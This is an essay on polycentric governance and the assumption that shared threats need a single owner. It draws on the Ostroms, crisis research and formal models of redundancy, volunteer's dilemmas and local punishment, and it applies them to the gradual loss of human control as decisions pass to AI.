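# Polycentric governance and the assumption that threats need a single owner

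## The idea that a threat needs one owner, and the polycentric alternative

In polycentric governance, many formally independent centers of decision overlap in what they govern, take account of one another and share some overarching rules. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in 1951, in a book about the freedom of science. Ten years later the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues applied it to American cities. He and his wife, Elinor Ostrom, then built a research program around it at Indiana University. In 2009 she shared the Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage fisheries, pastures and other shared resources.

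Polycentric governance runs against the single-owner assumption, the belief that a shared danger will be neglected unless one body has both the mandate and the power to deal with it. Many planners, economists and students of crisis hold this belief, and people have applied it to city smog, pandemics and climate change. It also bears on a more recent worry, that people could slowly lose control of their own institutions as decisions pass to AI.

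### Where the single-owner assumption comes from

Thomas Hobbes gave a famous early version of this idea in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people without a common power over them cannot rely on each other's promises, because whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other side will keep theirs. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish those who break their word.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin applied similar reasoning to natural resources in his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all herders. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra animal brings its owner 1 unit of benefit but does 3 units of damage to the pasture. The owner's share of the damage is 0.3, so the owner comes out 0.7 ahead. If all ten herders add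 an animal, each gains 1 and loses 3, and each ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had added one. Hardin saw two ways to avoid this outcome, dividing the pasture into private property or having the users agree to coercion.

The herders face a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all make a sacrifice, but each gains by leaving the sacrifice to others. Economists find such problems with two kinds of goods. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or an aquifer, is hard to keep people from using, and each use leaves less for others. A public good, such as national defense, is also hard to keep from people who have not paid for it, but one person's use does not reduce what is available to others. A shared threat often involves both. A warning about a new disease is a public good, since one laboratory can issue it and any number of governments can act on it. The atmosphere's capacity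 to absorb carbon dioxide is a common-pool resource, since every emitter uses some of it up.

In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) described and disputed the conventional theory that grew from this reasoning. According to that theory, people who choose independently and consider only their short-term material benefit will not take on the burden, so an external authority has to decide what each should do, monitor them and punish those who don't comply. She wrote that many scholars thought this so obviously true of climate change that few had asked whether it was the best theory to start from.

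In the 1950s, critics of American metropolitan government applied the same idea to cities. They objected that dozens of cities, counties and special districts governed each metropolitan area, with duplicated functions and overlapping jurisdictions. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), summed up the critics' diagnosis as "too many governments and not enough government." The critics wanted to merge the small units into large ones, and their ideal was a single dominant center, also called "Gargantua."

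The reformers were right about some problems. Pasadena had severe smog, and no city in southern California covered enough territory to control its own air quality. Local governments set up county air pollution districts, but even counties proved too small, and the state took on a growing share of the work.

Crisis researchers came to the question of ownership differently, by studying threats that authorities had years to deal with and did not. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) defined a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space. In their definition, smaller events foreshadow the threat, attention to it varies, and authorities fail to address it adequately. Antibiotic resistance is one of their examples. Hospitals deal with outbreaks of resistant bacteria as they occur, while the overprescription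 behind them continues. Another example is AIDS. American politicians avoided the subject for years, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

Nobody acts earlier on a creeping crisis partly because of how governments divide up the work. In *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, Boin and Lodge (2019) observed that almost every European bureaucracy now has a crisis room, and that formal risk management has spread too. Risk managers handle dangers that everyone agrees on, mostly through regulation, and crisis managers take over when something has gone wrong. A creeping crisis is neither an agreed risk nor an open emergency, so it is no one's job. Boin and colleagues concluded that "without defined ownership, an organized response in the early phase is unlikely."

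They also gave a reason to doubt that appointing an owner would be enough. Recognizing a creeping crisis means taking responsibility for it, and they summarized politicians' fear of doing so as "if you own it, you broke it." An official solely responsible for a slow threat has a motive to describe it as small, or to hope that it will mature after the next election. Treating a symptom can make matters worse, because public attention fades while the underlying cause continues.

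Their argument about ownership is a hypothesis, and they listed what determines ownership among the questions that research has still to answer. The definition of a creeping crisis also includes an inadequate response, so it excludes slow threats that many bodies handled well between them. Finding that creeping crises lack owners therefore does not show that threats without an owner usually go neglected. Testing that claim would require studying the successes as well.

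### A lead agency or a network

The European Union has had to face this choice because many of its crises cross borders and a national government can hardly manage them alone. In *Building European Union capacity to manage transboundary crises* (2013), Boin, Busuioc and Groenleer compared a centralized lead agency with a decentralized network on sense-making (working out what is going on), coordination and legitimacy. The EU had a network because it had built its crisis capacities piecemeal. They thought the network's shortcomings might make elements of a lead agency necessary, and that the likely result was a hybrid. In *Enhancing the EU's Transboundary Crisis Management Capacity*, Boin and Lodge also found a mix of plans, alert systems, regulations and ad hoc arrangements.

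Creating a lead agency is difficult in practice. Boin (2018), in *The Transboundary Crisis*, argued that both usual remedies, coordination and centralization, run into trouble once a crisis crosses borders. Coordination is hard because it is unclear which bodies matter or what authority each has, and there is little time to negotiate this. Governments also resist centralization because they are reluctant to hand decisions to an international body, especially during a crisis. Frontex, the EU's border agency, never received decision-making powers, and Boin was not surprised that it accomplished so little when migration to Europe peaked in 2015. The European Central Bank did gain power during the financial crisis, but with hardly any democratic control, and large groups of citizens thought its decisions unjust.

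A central authority may also be slow to learn what is happening. Boin noted that when the levees broke in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina, the federal government took more than 24 hours to understand that the city was under water.

Boin was writing about fast-moving crises, and the case against coordination rests largely on the shortage of time. A creeping crisis can leave years for negotiation, but it can still be unclear who should take part. Governments are also still reluctant to give up authority, and may well be more reluctant while the danger looks small. Boin accepted that coordination can succeed where the parties are able to trust each other immediately. One promising case is the ICT Response Board in the Netherlands, where private companies and the government prepare together for digital disasters. Boin left open whether such arrangements can work between countries.

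### What makes many centers a system

Vincent Ostrom and colleagues thought that the metropolitan reformers had condemned the existing arrangements before studying them. They proposed the word "polycentric" for "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other." They added that the many governments of a metropolis function as a system to the extent that they "take each other into account." Governments can do this by watching each other's performance as they compete, by signing contracts and undertaking things jointly, or by using a common mechanism, such as a court, to settle conflicts. Whether the governments of a particular region do any of this is an empirical question that cannot be answered by counting them.

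Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, made a common framework part of the definition, with centers that have limited and autonomous powers and operate under an overarching set of rules. They traced the idea to Polanyi's account of science. Scientists choose their own problems and methods, but their efforts do not usually scatter, because they share the aim of finding the truth. No director could steer them to the truth, since nobody knows it beforehand. Progress comes through trial and error among many people who adjust to one another.

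People often confuse polycentric governance with decentralization and with fragmentation. Suppose several towns pump water from the same aquifer. If a state agency lets each town set its own limit but can withdraw that permission at any time, the arrangement is decentralized but still has one center. If the towns are independent and each pumps without regard to the rest, the arrangement is fragmented, and Hardin's reasoning suggests that the aquifer will run low. If the towns are independent but watch each other's pumping, bargain over shares and accept a court's ruling when bargaining fails, the arrangement is polycentric. The fragmented and polycentric towns look the same on an organization chart but behave differently, so a critic who sees only overlapping jurisdictions will miss the difference.

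A polycentric system can also contain a body with sole charge of one task. Los Angeles alone built the first great aqueduct into its region, and required neighboring areas to join the city to get the water. This caused enough opposition to block any later project that lacked consent. To bring water from the Colorado River, the cities negotiated through the League of California Cities, which served as neutral ground, and formed a Metropolitan Water District to build and run the new aqueduct. The district matched the size of the problem, and the cities remained separate for everything else.

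Vincent Ostrom and colleagues wrote that "no a priori judgment can be made" about whether a polycentric system or a single jurisdiction, which they called Gargantua, is adequate. Gargantua suits harbors, airports and imported water. It is apt to be clumsy with small matters because requests must pass through a complex hierarchy. Residents might wait two or three years for a sidewalk, even when they were paying for it themselves.

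The same article acknowledges that in a polycentric system, no community has much incentive to pay the full cost of controlling a harm it shares with its neighbors. A town that enforces pollution rules alone puts its own firms at a disadvantage, so each town uses the others' inaction to excuse its own. Cooperation comes easily when costs and benefits fall evenly, as when fire departments sign mutual aid agreements because a great fire might break out anywhere. When some communities gain less than others from a common effort, they may refuse to pay their share. The authors accepted that there must then be some mechanism that can bring everyone in, with sanctions if necessary.

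Informal bargaining had its own drawbacks. It worked only while the parties were close to unanimous, since each agency could veto what it disliked. Local officials who feared that an open quarrel would bring in the state also tended to negotiate in secret and suppress information about their differences. This gives reason to doubt that many authorities will learn from each other, because the independence that lets a town try something new also gives its officials a reason to hide disagreement from outsiders.

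### Why Elinor Ostrom expected it to work

In her 2010 article on climate change, Elinor Ostrom gave several general reasons to expect many centers to do well. People who live with a problem have local knowledge that a distant authority lacks. Independent units can try different rules and borrow the ones that work for their neighbors. When one unit makes a mistake, the others can take it as a warning, instead of everyone being affected at once as they would be under a single authority.

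Ostrom's answer to Hobbes and Hardin is mutual monitoring. In the conventional theory, only an outside authority watches and punishes. Her research had led her to think that people will often accept a short-term loss if they see a long-term benefit and believe that most others are doing their part. They need a way to find out whether the others are complying, and a chance to earn a reputation for keeping their word. Units that deal with each other repeatedly can provide both. She argued that even a government with full legal powers depends on this kind of trust, because enforcing a rule costs far more when citizens want to evade it.

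Her remaining reason is that problems differ in scale. A playground affects a neighborhood, smog a region and greenhouse gases the planet, so no single size of government suits them all. Larger units in a polycentric system can deal with members who do not contribute, restrain local tyrants and pay for major scientific research. One body can also decide on a service while another produces it. Under the Lakewood Plan, which Vincent Ostrom and colleagues described, small cities in Los Angeles County bought policing from the county in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with its support. Each city chose how much protection it wanted, and the county was large enough to provide it efficiently. Similarly, a small country could decide which dangers to monitor and have a laboratory abroad do the monitoring.

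Elinor Ostrom acknowledged that polycentric governance has limits. "No governance system is perfect," she wrote, and no arrangement can completely prevent people from taking advantage of others' efforts. She called global efforts on climate a necessary part of the long-term solution and objected only to waiting for them.

It is less certain how far her reasons extend. The evidence she cited against the conventional theory came mostly from small and medium-sized groups and from comparisons of city police departments. She extended her case to global problems by arguing that scholars, who had wrongly assumed that only the largest scale mattered for cities, might be making the same mistake about the world. That parallel is a good reason to look again, but the cities of California had to obey the rulings of state courts, and countries have nothing as strong above them. Her case also relied on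 the fact that many actions against climate change, such as insulating a house, pay for themselves locally, so a threat would be a harder test if the actions against it had no such side benefits.

### A gradual loss of control over AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over their societies without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people can vote, buy, protest and organize, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and cultures need people to make and pass on ideas. If AI systems come to do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people, and those who run them will have less reason to give people what they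 want. Gradual loss of control here means that people slowly become less able to steer their institutions as decisions pass to AI.

Each step could be reasonable for whoever takes it. A company that keeps humans in charge of decisions its rivals have automated may lose business, and a government may fear the same in dealing with a rival state, so both face pressure like that on Hardin's herders. Effects can also spread from one part of society to another, for instance when firms that rely on AI use their wealth to influence the laws that govern it. Kulveit and colleagues feared that the process could pass a point beyond which people could no longer reverse it, and that AI might by then have weakened the institutions meant to respond. Their argument is about what could happen, and no society has gone through the whole process. If they are right, it would be an unusually difficult creeping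 crisis, since control would not be lost on any single day and it would not be obvious which agency should respond.

### Four tasks

Dealing with this sort of threat takes four things, and a single owner may be much better at some than at others.

Someone has to notice the threat, which means seeing that scattered incidents have a common cause. This is close to a best-shot task, which succeeds if any one participant does it well. Many independent watchers should have an advantage over a single one, provided that they do not all rely on the same information and that somebody listens to the one who is right.

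Different bodies then have to pool what they know, because a hospital, a regulator and a company may each hold information that means little on its own. A central office can demand that information, although the flooding of New Orleans shows how long news may take to reach it. Independent bodies may share more readily with equals than with a superior, or they may keep quiet, as the local officials in California did about their disagreements.

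They also have to bargain over what to do, whereas a lead agency can decide alone if people accept its right to. If every member of a network holds a veto, the resulting decision may be weak or late.

Finally, every relevant actor has to refrain from whatever is causing the harm. In the worst case, this is a weakest-link task, which fails if any one participant doesn't do its part. The argument for a single owner is strongest here, and Vincent Ostrom and colleagues conceded the need for sanctions here. But an owner can restrain only those under its authority, and no existing body has authority over all the companies and governments that develop AI.

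## What formal models predict about many watchers and many deciders

Three mediocre watchers can miss fewer threats than one good one if they fail for different reasons. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau applied this idea to government. He argued that duplication makes an organization reliable, because one part can fail without bringing down the whole, whereas reformers tended to see overlapping agencies as waste. Advocates of polycentric governance still use his argument. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI governance, holds that many centers of authority with overlapping jurisdictions create "resilience through redundancy." Simple models give a rough idea of how much resilience to expect and what its drawbacks are, and both differ for noticing a threat, pooling knowledge, agreeing what to do and holding back from action.

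### Independent watchers and shared blind spots

Suppose that each watcher misses 20% of threats, independently of the others. Two watchers would both miss the same threat 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and three would all miss it 0.8% of the time. Ten would all miss about one threat in ten million, although none of them is especially reliable alone.

This multiplication works only if the watchers miss threats independently of one another. Real watchers often read the same reports, learned the same theories or bought the same software. Several safeguards can then fail at once for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each watcher's misses have a cause that blinds all three, that cause alone makes them all miss 2% of threats. Each watcher misses another 18% for reasons of its own, and all three do so together about 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.6% of the time. Their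 joint miss rate is therefore about 2.6%, more than three times the rate for independent watchers.

Adding watchers does little about this. Ten of them would still miss 2% of threats, because the shared cause affects them all. Halving the shared cause would do more, cutting the miss rate for three watchers to about 1.7%. The number of agencies watching a threat is therefore a poor measure of safety. Three agencies with separate sources of information would do better than a hundred with this modest overlap in their blind spots, and the overlap could be much larger if, say, they all relied on the same AI model.

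### The price in false alarms

Watchers can also raise false alarms, and more watchers will raise more of them. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's work into a broader theory of organizational reliability to ask how far NASA's structure contributed to the loss of the space shuttle. A space agency can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one, and an arrangement that prevents one mistake may encourage the other.

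Suppose three bodies watch over an activity, and each misses 10% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases, with errors independent of the others'. If any one of them can stop the activity, a threat gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, but they wrongly stop the activity in 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of harmless cases. If all three must agree to stop it, they almost never stop a harmless activity, but they let through 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of real threats.

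| Who can stop the activity | Threats missed | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body, deciding alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three together | 27% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three to agree misses fewer threats than a single body does and raises fewer false alarms. Letting any one of them act may be better or worse than that, depending on how common threats are and how bad each kind of error is. If one case in a hundred is a real threat, the any-one rule produces about 14 false alarms for every real one, and people may stop listening. On these figures, it is better than the two-of-three rule only if missing a threat is at least about 500 times as bad as a false alarm. That could well be true of an irreversible disaster, but it is hardly true of most things governments regulate.

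The unanimity rule misses more threats as a network grows. With ten bodies that can each veto action, the miss rate rises to 65%, even though each body is right about nine threats in ten. The informal bargaining among Californian local governments had this weakness, because each agency could block what it disliked. A polycentric system can avoid it by using different rules for different steps, for instance letting any member start an investigation but requiring a majority to impose a ban.

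### What watchers gain by pooling what they know

A slow threat may leave traces too faint for any one body to act on. Suppose five agencies each track an indicator, such as hospital admissions or complaints about a product, that varies at random around its normal level with a standard deviation of 1. The threat raises each indicator by 1 on average. An agency that sees a rise of 1 can conclude very little, since chance alone produces a rise at least that large about 16% of the time.

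Suppose first that each of the five agencies decides separately whether to raise the alarm, and that the public will tolerate an overall false-alarm rate of about 2.3%. Each agency must then keep its own rate down to about 0.46%, which means raising the alarm only when its reading is at least 2.6 standard deviations above normal. The threat raises the average reading by only 1 standard deviation, so an agency detects it only when random variation adds at least another 1.6, which happens about 5.4% of the time. The probability that at least one of the five agencies raises the alarm is 1 − 0.946⁵, or about 24%.

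Now suppose that they average their readings. Random variation partly cancels out, so the standard deviation falls from 1 for a single reading to 1/√5, or about 0.45, for the average of five independent readings. The threat raises all five readings by the same amount, so averaging doesn't reduce the rise, which is now √5, or about 2.24, standard deviations above normal. An alarm set at 2 of these smaller standard deviations has the same false-alarm rate of 2.3%, and it detects the threat about 59% of the time.

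The five agencies have the same instruments in both cases, but they are fragmented when they keep their readings to themselves and closer to being polycentric when they share them. Even two agencies that pooled their data would detect the threat 28% of the time, slightly more often than five that did not. If one of the five withholds its data, the other four still detect the threat half the time by pooling theirs.

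These figures assume that the random errors are independent. If half of the variance in the readings came from a source common to all the agencies, the pooled alarm would detect the threat only about 24% of the time, and adding more agencies could not raise that above 28%. The example also assumes that everyone already knows which indicators belong together. In a creeping crisis that may be the hardest thing to find out, and agencies that don't know they are looking at the same problem can't benefit from averaging their readings.

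The calculation doesn't require a single owner. A central office with the power to demand data could work out the average, but so could anyone with access to a shared database, as long as the agencies enter their readings, including the ones that embarrass them.

### When each waits for another to act

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a situation in which having more potential rescuers can make rescue less likely. One volunteer is enough to provide something that everybody wants, but volunteering is a burden and each player would rather someone else did it.

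Suppose N bodies know about a threat, and any one of them can deal with it at a cost of c. If at least one does, each body gains b, which is greater than c. They all decide at the same time, without seeing what the others do. A body on its own would certainly act, because it would gain b − c. With others around, it might hope that one of them will act, so that it gains b without bearing the cost.

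Let q be the probability that any given body does nothing. A body that acts gets b − c for certain. A body that waits gets b unless the other N − 1 all wait too, so on average it gets b(1 − q^(N−1)). If acting paid better, everyone would act, and each would then regret having paid for something it could have had free. If waiting paid better, everyone would wait, and each would wish it had acted. When all the bodies behave alike, the balance point is therefore where the two are equal:

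b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The probability that nobody acts is q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If the burden of acting is half the benefit to each body, two bodies both fail to act 25% of the time, and ten all fail to act 46% of the time. As N grows, this probability approaches c/b, here 50%. If the burden is only a tenth of the benefit, the probability is 1% for two bodies and about 8% for ten. Having many bodies is therefore a small problem for easy acts, such as passing on a warning, and a serious one for burdensome acts, such as closing an industry.

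This is perhaps the neatest formal case for the single-owner assumption, because one responsible body would act every time. The result also holds under some changes to the model. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, found that the chance that nobody acts still rises with group size when several people may volunteer but only one has to do the work. In *Cooperation as a volunteers dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, the problem persists even among close relatives. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* disputes that people really behave this way, arguing that the prediction about group size lacks empirical support.

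The model also has equilibria that escape the dilemma, in which one particular body acts and the rest rely on it. None of them has a reason to change, because the volunteer knows that no one else will step in and the others know that they needn't. The bodies only have to know whose turn it is, so a duty roster among equals would be enough. The single-owner assumption combines this mandate to act with power over the other bodies, which the volunteer's dilemma doesn't require.

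The same temptation can affect watchers while they are watching. Earlier theories of redundancy treated each agency's behavior as fixed, but Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modeled a political superior who decides how many agencies to put on a task, knowing that they will choose their own policies or levels of effort and may not share the superior's aims. If three watchers who each miss 20% of threats relax because they trust one another, they lose much of the benefit of being three. Once each misses more than about 58%, the three together miss more threats than one attentive watcher would.

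After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more security forces may produce less security, and gave reasons why. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, listed three: common-mode error (the shared failure described above); social shirking, in which guards leave the work to each other; and overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan then simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three reasons, including common-mode error.

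Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, thought there were further drawbacks, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team, and saw some signs of these at American nuclear plants. But Bunn concluded that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. That seems right for agencies too. Shirking and shared blind spots reduce the gain from redundancy, but they have to be quite severe to turn it into a loss.

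### Tasks that depend on the best, the total or the worst

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, contrasted this with weakest-link and best-shot tasks. Keeping up a dike is a weakest-link task if each farmer maintains one stretch, because the lowest stretch determines whether the land floods. Searching for a vaccine is a best-shot task if several laboratories take part and only one needs to succeed.

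Hirshleifer found that when contributions are voluntary, people's tendency to contribute too little is milder than usual under the weakest-link rule, even though one failure ruins everything, and worse than usual under the best-shot rule. A farmer who neglects the dike floods his own land, however hard his neighbors work. A laboratory that does nothing can still hope for someone else's vaccine, which puts it in the volunteer's dilemma. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed the pattern in experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

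This seems to undermine the view that a single owner is most useful where everyone has to do their part. But *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian's analysis of computer security, gives a reason to be less hopeful. In his model, each participant weighs the cost of effort against the value of having the system work. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone puts in only as much effort as is worthwhile for the participant with the least to gain relative to the cost.

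In Varian's model, if each unit of effort cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion, a participant stops once that chance has fallen to the participant's ratio of cost to benefit. Take ten participants whose ratios range from 0.05 to 0.5. If only the best effort counts, the participant with the lowest ratio brings the chance of failure down to 5%. If only the worst effort counts, as in a weakest-link task, the chance stays at 50% or higher. Adding participants to a weakest-link task makes no difference if they are all identical, and farmers on the same coast are much alike. But when participants differ, as governments and companies usually do, each newcomer may have a higher ratio than anyone so far, so reliability tends to fall as the group grows.

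Even identical participants can get stuck doing too little, because if each expects low effort from the others, low effort is the sensible response. Varian found that this problem goes away if participants act in turn and can see what earlier participants did. He also found that in a weakest-link task, making people pay for any damage that occurs is not generally enough to produce the best level of effort. A court has to set a standard of care and hold liable those who fall short of it. Participants then also know what to expect of each other. Such a court doesn't have to manage the system, and its role is close to that of the overarching rules that polycentric theory already calls for.

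The economist Scott Barrett used a similar scheme for problems between countries. In Anomaly's (2009) summary, from a review of *Why Cooperate?*, a system for deflecting an asteroid needs only one capable country, while eradicating polio needs every country. Slowing climate change falls in between because it depends on countries' total effort, so inaction by a country as small as Monaco makes little difference. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) divides the scale more finely, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" tasks between the extremes.

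Noticing belongs near the best-shot end of the scale, although false alarms limit how many watchers are worth adding. Thorough investigation requires enough resources that the volunteer's dilemma applies. Pooling is closer to a sum, since each contribution in the example of the five agencies helped and none was essential. Agreement is a weakest-link task if every party holds a veto and is easier under majority rule, so whoever writes the rules partly determines where it falls on the scale.

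Restraint is harder to classify. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* covers "mutual restraint" and weakest links in separate chapters. A few offenders are tolerable if the harm depends on everyone's combined actions, as with carbon dioxide, but if a single offender can cause the whole harm, restraint is a weakest-link task and becomes much less likely to succeed as the number of parties grows. If ten parties each have an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten will do so is only about 60%.

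A farmer who neglects the dike gains little by it, but a party that breaks a promise of restraint may gain a great deal, at least for a while. If each party does better by breaking the promise whatever the others do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and only penalties or a long-term relationship can hold them to it. If each prefers to hold back as long as the others do, they are in an assurance game, and good information about one another may be enough. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that it is unsettled which game describes AI development. In one formal model it cites, by Abraham and colleagues, the game is a prisoner's dilemma under only some conditions and an assurance game under the rest. Elinor Ostrom's mutual monitoring would work much better in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma.

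### Local punishment and global punishment

The best-known formal result in favor of many centers comes from *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013). The paper uses a model intended to resemble climate change to compare one global institution that punishes free-riders with many local ones.

In the main example, 100 players repeatedly form groups of four. Each player starts with an endowment, set here at 1. Cooperators pay 0.1 toward a common goal and defectors pay nothing. If at least three of the four pay, everyone in the group keeps what they have left. If fewer pay, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses everything. Some players are punishers, who pay the 0.1 plus a tax of 0.03 to support an institution that fines each defector 0.3. In a successful group, a cooperator ends up with 0.9 and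 a defector with 1, or 0.7 if fined. Players sometimes compare themselves with others and tend to copy those who are doing better, and they occasionally switch strategies at random.

A local institution works within one group and needs one of the group's four members to be a punisher. The global institution fines defectors in every group but needs 25 punishers among the 100 players, which is the same proportion.

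When the risk of disaster was 20%, groups reached their goal 56.6% of the time under local institutions and 0.05% of the time under the global one. At a 50% risk, the figures were 97.6% and 95.3%, because fear of the disaster was enough to make most groups cooperate without any institution. Local punishment therefore mattered most when people thought the danger was small, as they often do in a creeping crisis.

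The gap arises because small institutions are easier to start and maintain. If a tenth of the players are punishers, about a third of randomly formed groups will contain at least one, and those groups can discipline their members. A global institution would not exist yet. If one does form, it quickly drives out defectors and then seems unnecessary. Cooperators who don't pay the tax then do slightly better than punishers, others copy them, the institution loses its funding, and defection returns.

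Two assumptions limit what follows from this, and the more important is that disaster strikes each group separately. A group that meets its goal is safe even if all the others fail. That is true of a village that looks after its own well, but not of the climate, because a country that cuts its emissions still suffers from everybody else's. If safety required nearly every group to succeed, a success rate of 56.6% would count as a failure too.

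The other assumption is that the global institution depends on voluntary contributions. This makes it much more like the United Nations, the example Vasconcelos and colleagues gave, than like Hobbes's sovereign, who can tax people against their will. The model is good evidence that a voluntary world body would be fragile, but it has little bearing on an authority that can compel people, which is what many believers in a single owner have in mind.

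### What other models have added

*Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2019), by a partly overlapping team, models cooperation without punishment. In the model, 100 players can join coalitions or stay outside, and members can contribute or free-ride. Players know only how well different kinds of players are doing. In a single large coalition, everyone receives the same benefit but contributors also bear a cost, so free-riders always appear to be doing better and cooperation collapses. When coalitions are smaller and overlap, each contribution raises the benefit in the contributor's own coalitions. Contributors' groups then do better on average, and other players can see that contributing is worthwhile.

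The advantage here comes from information, and it would shrink if the players understood the game from the start. The model also assumes that actors behave the same way in every coalition they join and that no actor is powerful enough to enforce cooperation. In the worked example, half of the benefit went only to coalition members, which gave actors a reason to join. Restraint toward a global danger probably wouldn't often bring such a private reward.

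In a more recent model, local institutions also helped, but the effect was smaller. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) used groups of eight, in which six members had to contribute for the group to succeed. It measured how high the risk had to be before half of the groups succeeded. Without institutions, the risk had to be about 75.5%. Local punishment lowered this threshold to 69.5%, and local rewards lowered it to 67.5%. It fell to 64% when the founders of local institutions voted on whether to punish or reward. At low risk, nearly everyone still defected.

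That is far from the 2013 result, in which local punishment rescued more than half of the groups at a risk of 20%. The larger groups probably explain part of the difference, and the smaller fines probably explain more. In the earlier model, one punisher's tax of 0.03 paid for a fine of 0.3 on every defector in the group. In the later one, an institution can spend only twice what it collects, so two punishers fund fines totaling 0.12, split among all the defectors. With two defectors, each loses 0.06, which is less than the 0.1 saved by not contributing. Local institutions can overcome indifference to a danger when a small tax funds large fines, but they struggle otherwise.

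Garrido and colleagues did not provide an independent check on the 2013 model's main comparison. They did not test a global institution again, and two of them, Santos and Pacheco, had also built the 2013 model. Other modelers have been more favorable to central governance. The title of a 2019 modeling paper by Szolnoki and colleagues says that central governance based on monitoring and reporting "solves" the same dilemma.

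*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) supports the suspicion that local institutions do best against local harm. In its model, groups harvest a renewable resource, and successful groups tend to spread. Groups with rules about common property and its boundaries could emerge and last when the dilemma lay below the level at which this selection worked, so that a group that overused its own land bore the harm itself. This kind of selection is not available for a danger to the whole world, because there are no other worlds to learn from. Local schemes may also draw effort away from a global one. In an experiment described in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, a local option reduced global contributions without raising total contributions.

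All these models assume that whoever is in charge will use the power honestly. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, people save money by sharing the fixed costs of a center that makes decisions for them, but the center can exploit them. The center is restrained by the fear that members it exploits will leave, which would raise costs for everyone who remains, including the center. This restraint weakens as membership grows. Suppose running the center costs 100. With five members, each pays 20, and one departure raises that to 25, so the center pays 5 more. With fifty members, each pays 2, and one departure costs the center about 0.04.

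It follows that the threat of leaving keeps a center from exploiting its members only up to a certain group size. That size is larger when members are good at detecting exploitation, and smaller when they are locked in for long periods or when the center gains a lot by exploiting them. If the population is larger than that, several centers are needed for everyone to belong to one that doesn't exploit them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also ran ten simulations with 30 AI agents each. Several centers kept forming, but the groups didn't become stable. Agents gathered in large groups to save money, the centers began to exploit them, members left, and new groups formed.

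This argument against a single owner applies even where one would be the most efficient choice, but it depends on members being able to leave for a rival center, and members of a world authority would have none to join. Auditing or legal sanctions would have to take the place of leaving, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues accepted that such checks could keep a center accountable beyond the size their formula allows.

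## What laboratory experiments show

Formal models have to make assumptions about how people behave. Experimenters can test those assumptions by having people play a similar game and paying them according to the result. In most experiments relevant to shared threats, six to ten players use up a common resource or save toward a common target, and none has authority over the others.

### Talk and fines among eight players

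Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this by letting players make promises, punish each other, or do both. In each round, eight players divided their tokens between a market that paid a fixed return and a common-pool resource that paid less per token as players put more tokens into it. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), Elinor Ostrom reported that the group would earn most with 36 tokens in the common-pool resource, but self-interested players would put in 8 each, or 64 altogether.

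In a simple example, a token earns 5 cents in the safe market, while a token in the commons earns 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token there. With 36 tokens in the commons, each earns 14 cents, which is 9 more than in the safe market, so the group gains 36 × 9 = 324 cents by using the commons. With 64 tokens, each earns 2 cents more than in the safe market, and the group's gain falls to 128 cents. The group can't easily stay at 36 because a player who adds one token to an equal share of the 36 gains about 7.6 cents, while the other seven players together lose about 7.9 cents.

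When the players couldn't communicate, they did even worse than this theory predicts. At first they put more than the predicted 64 tokens into the commons, and they approached that number only slowly. If anything, Hardin underestimated how much strangers who cannot talk will overuse a commons.

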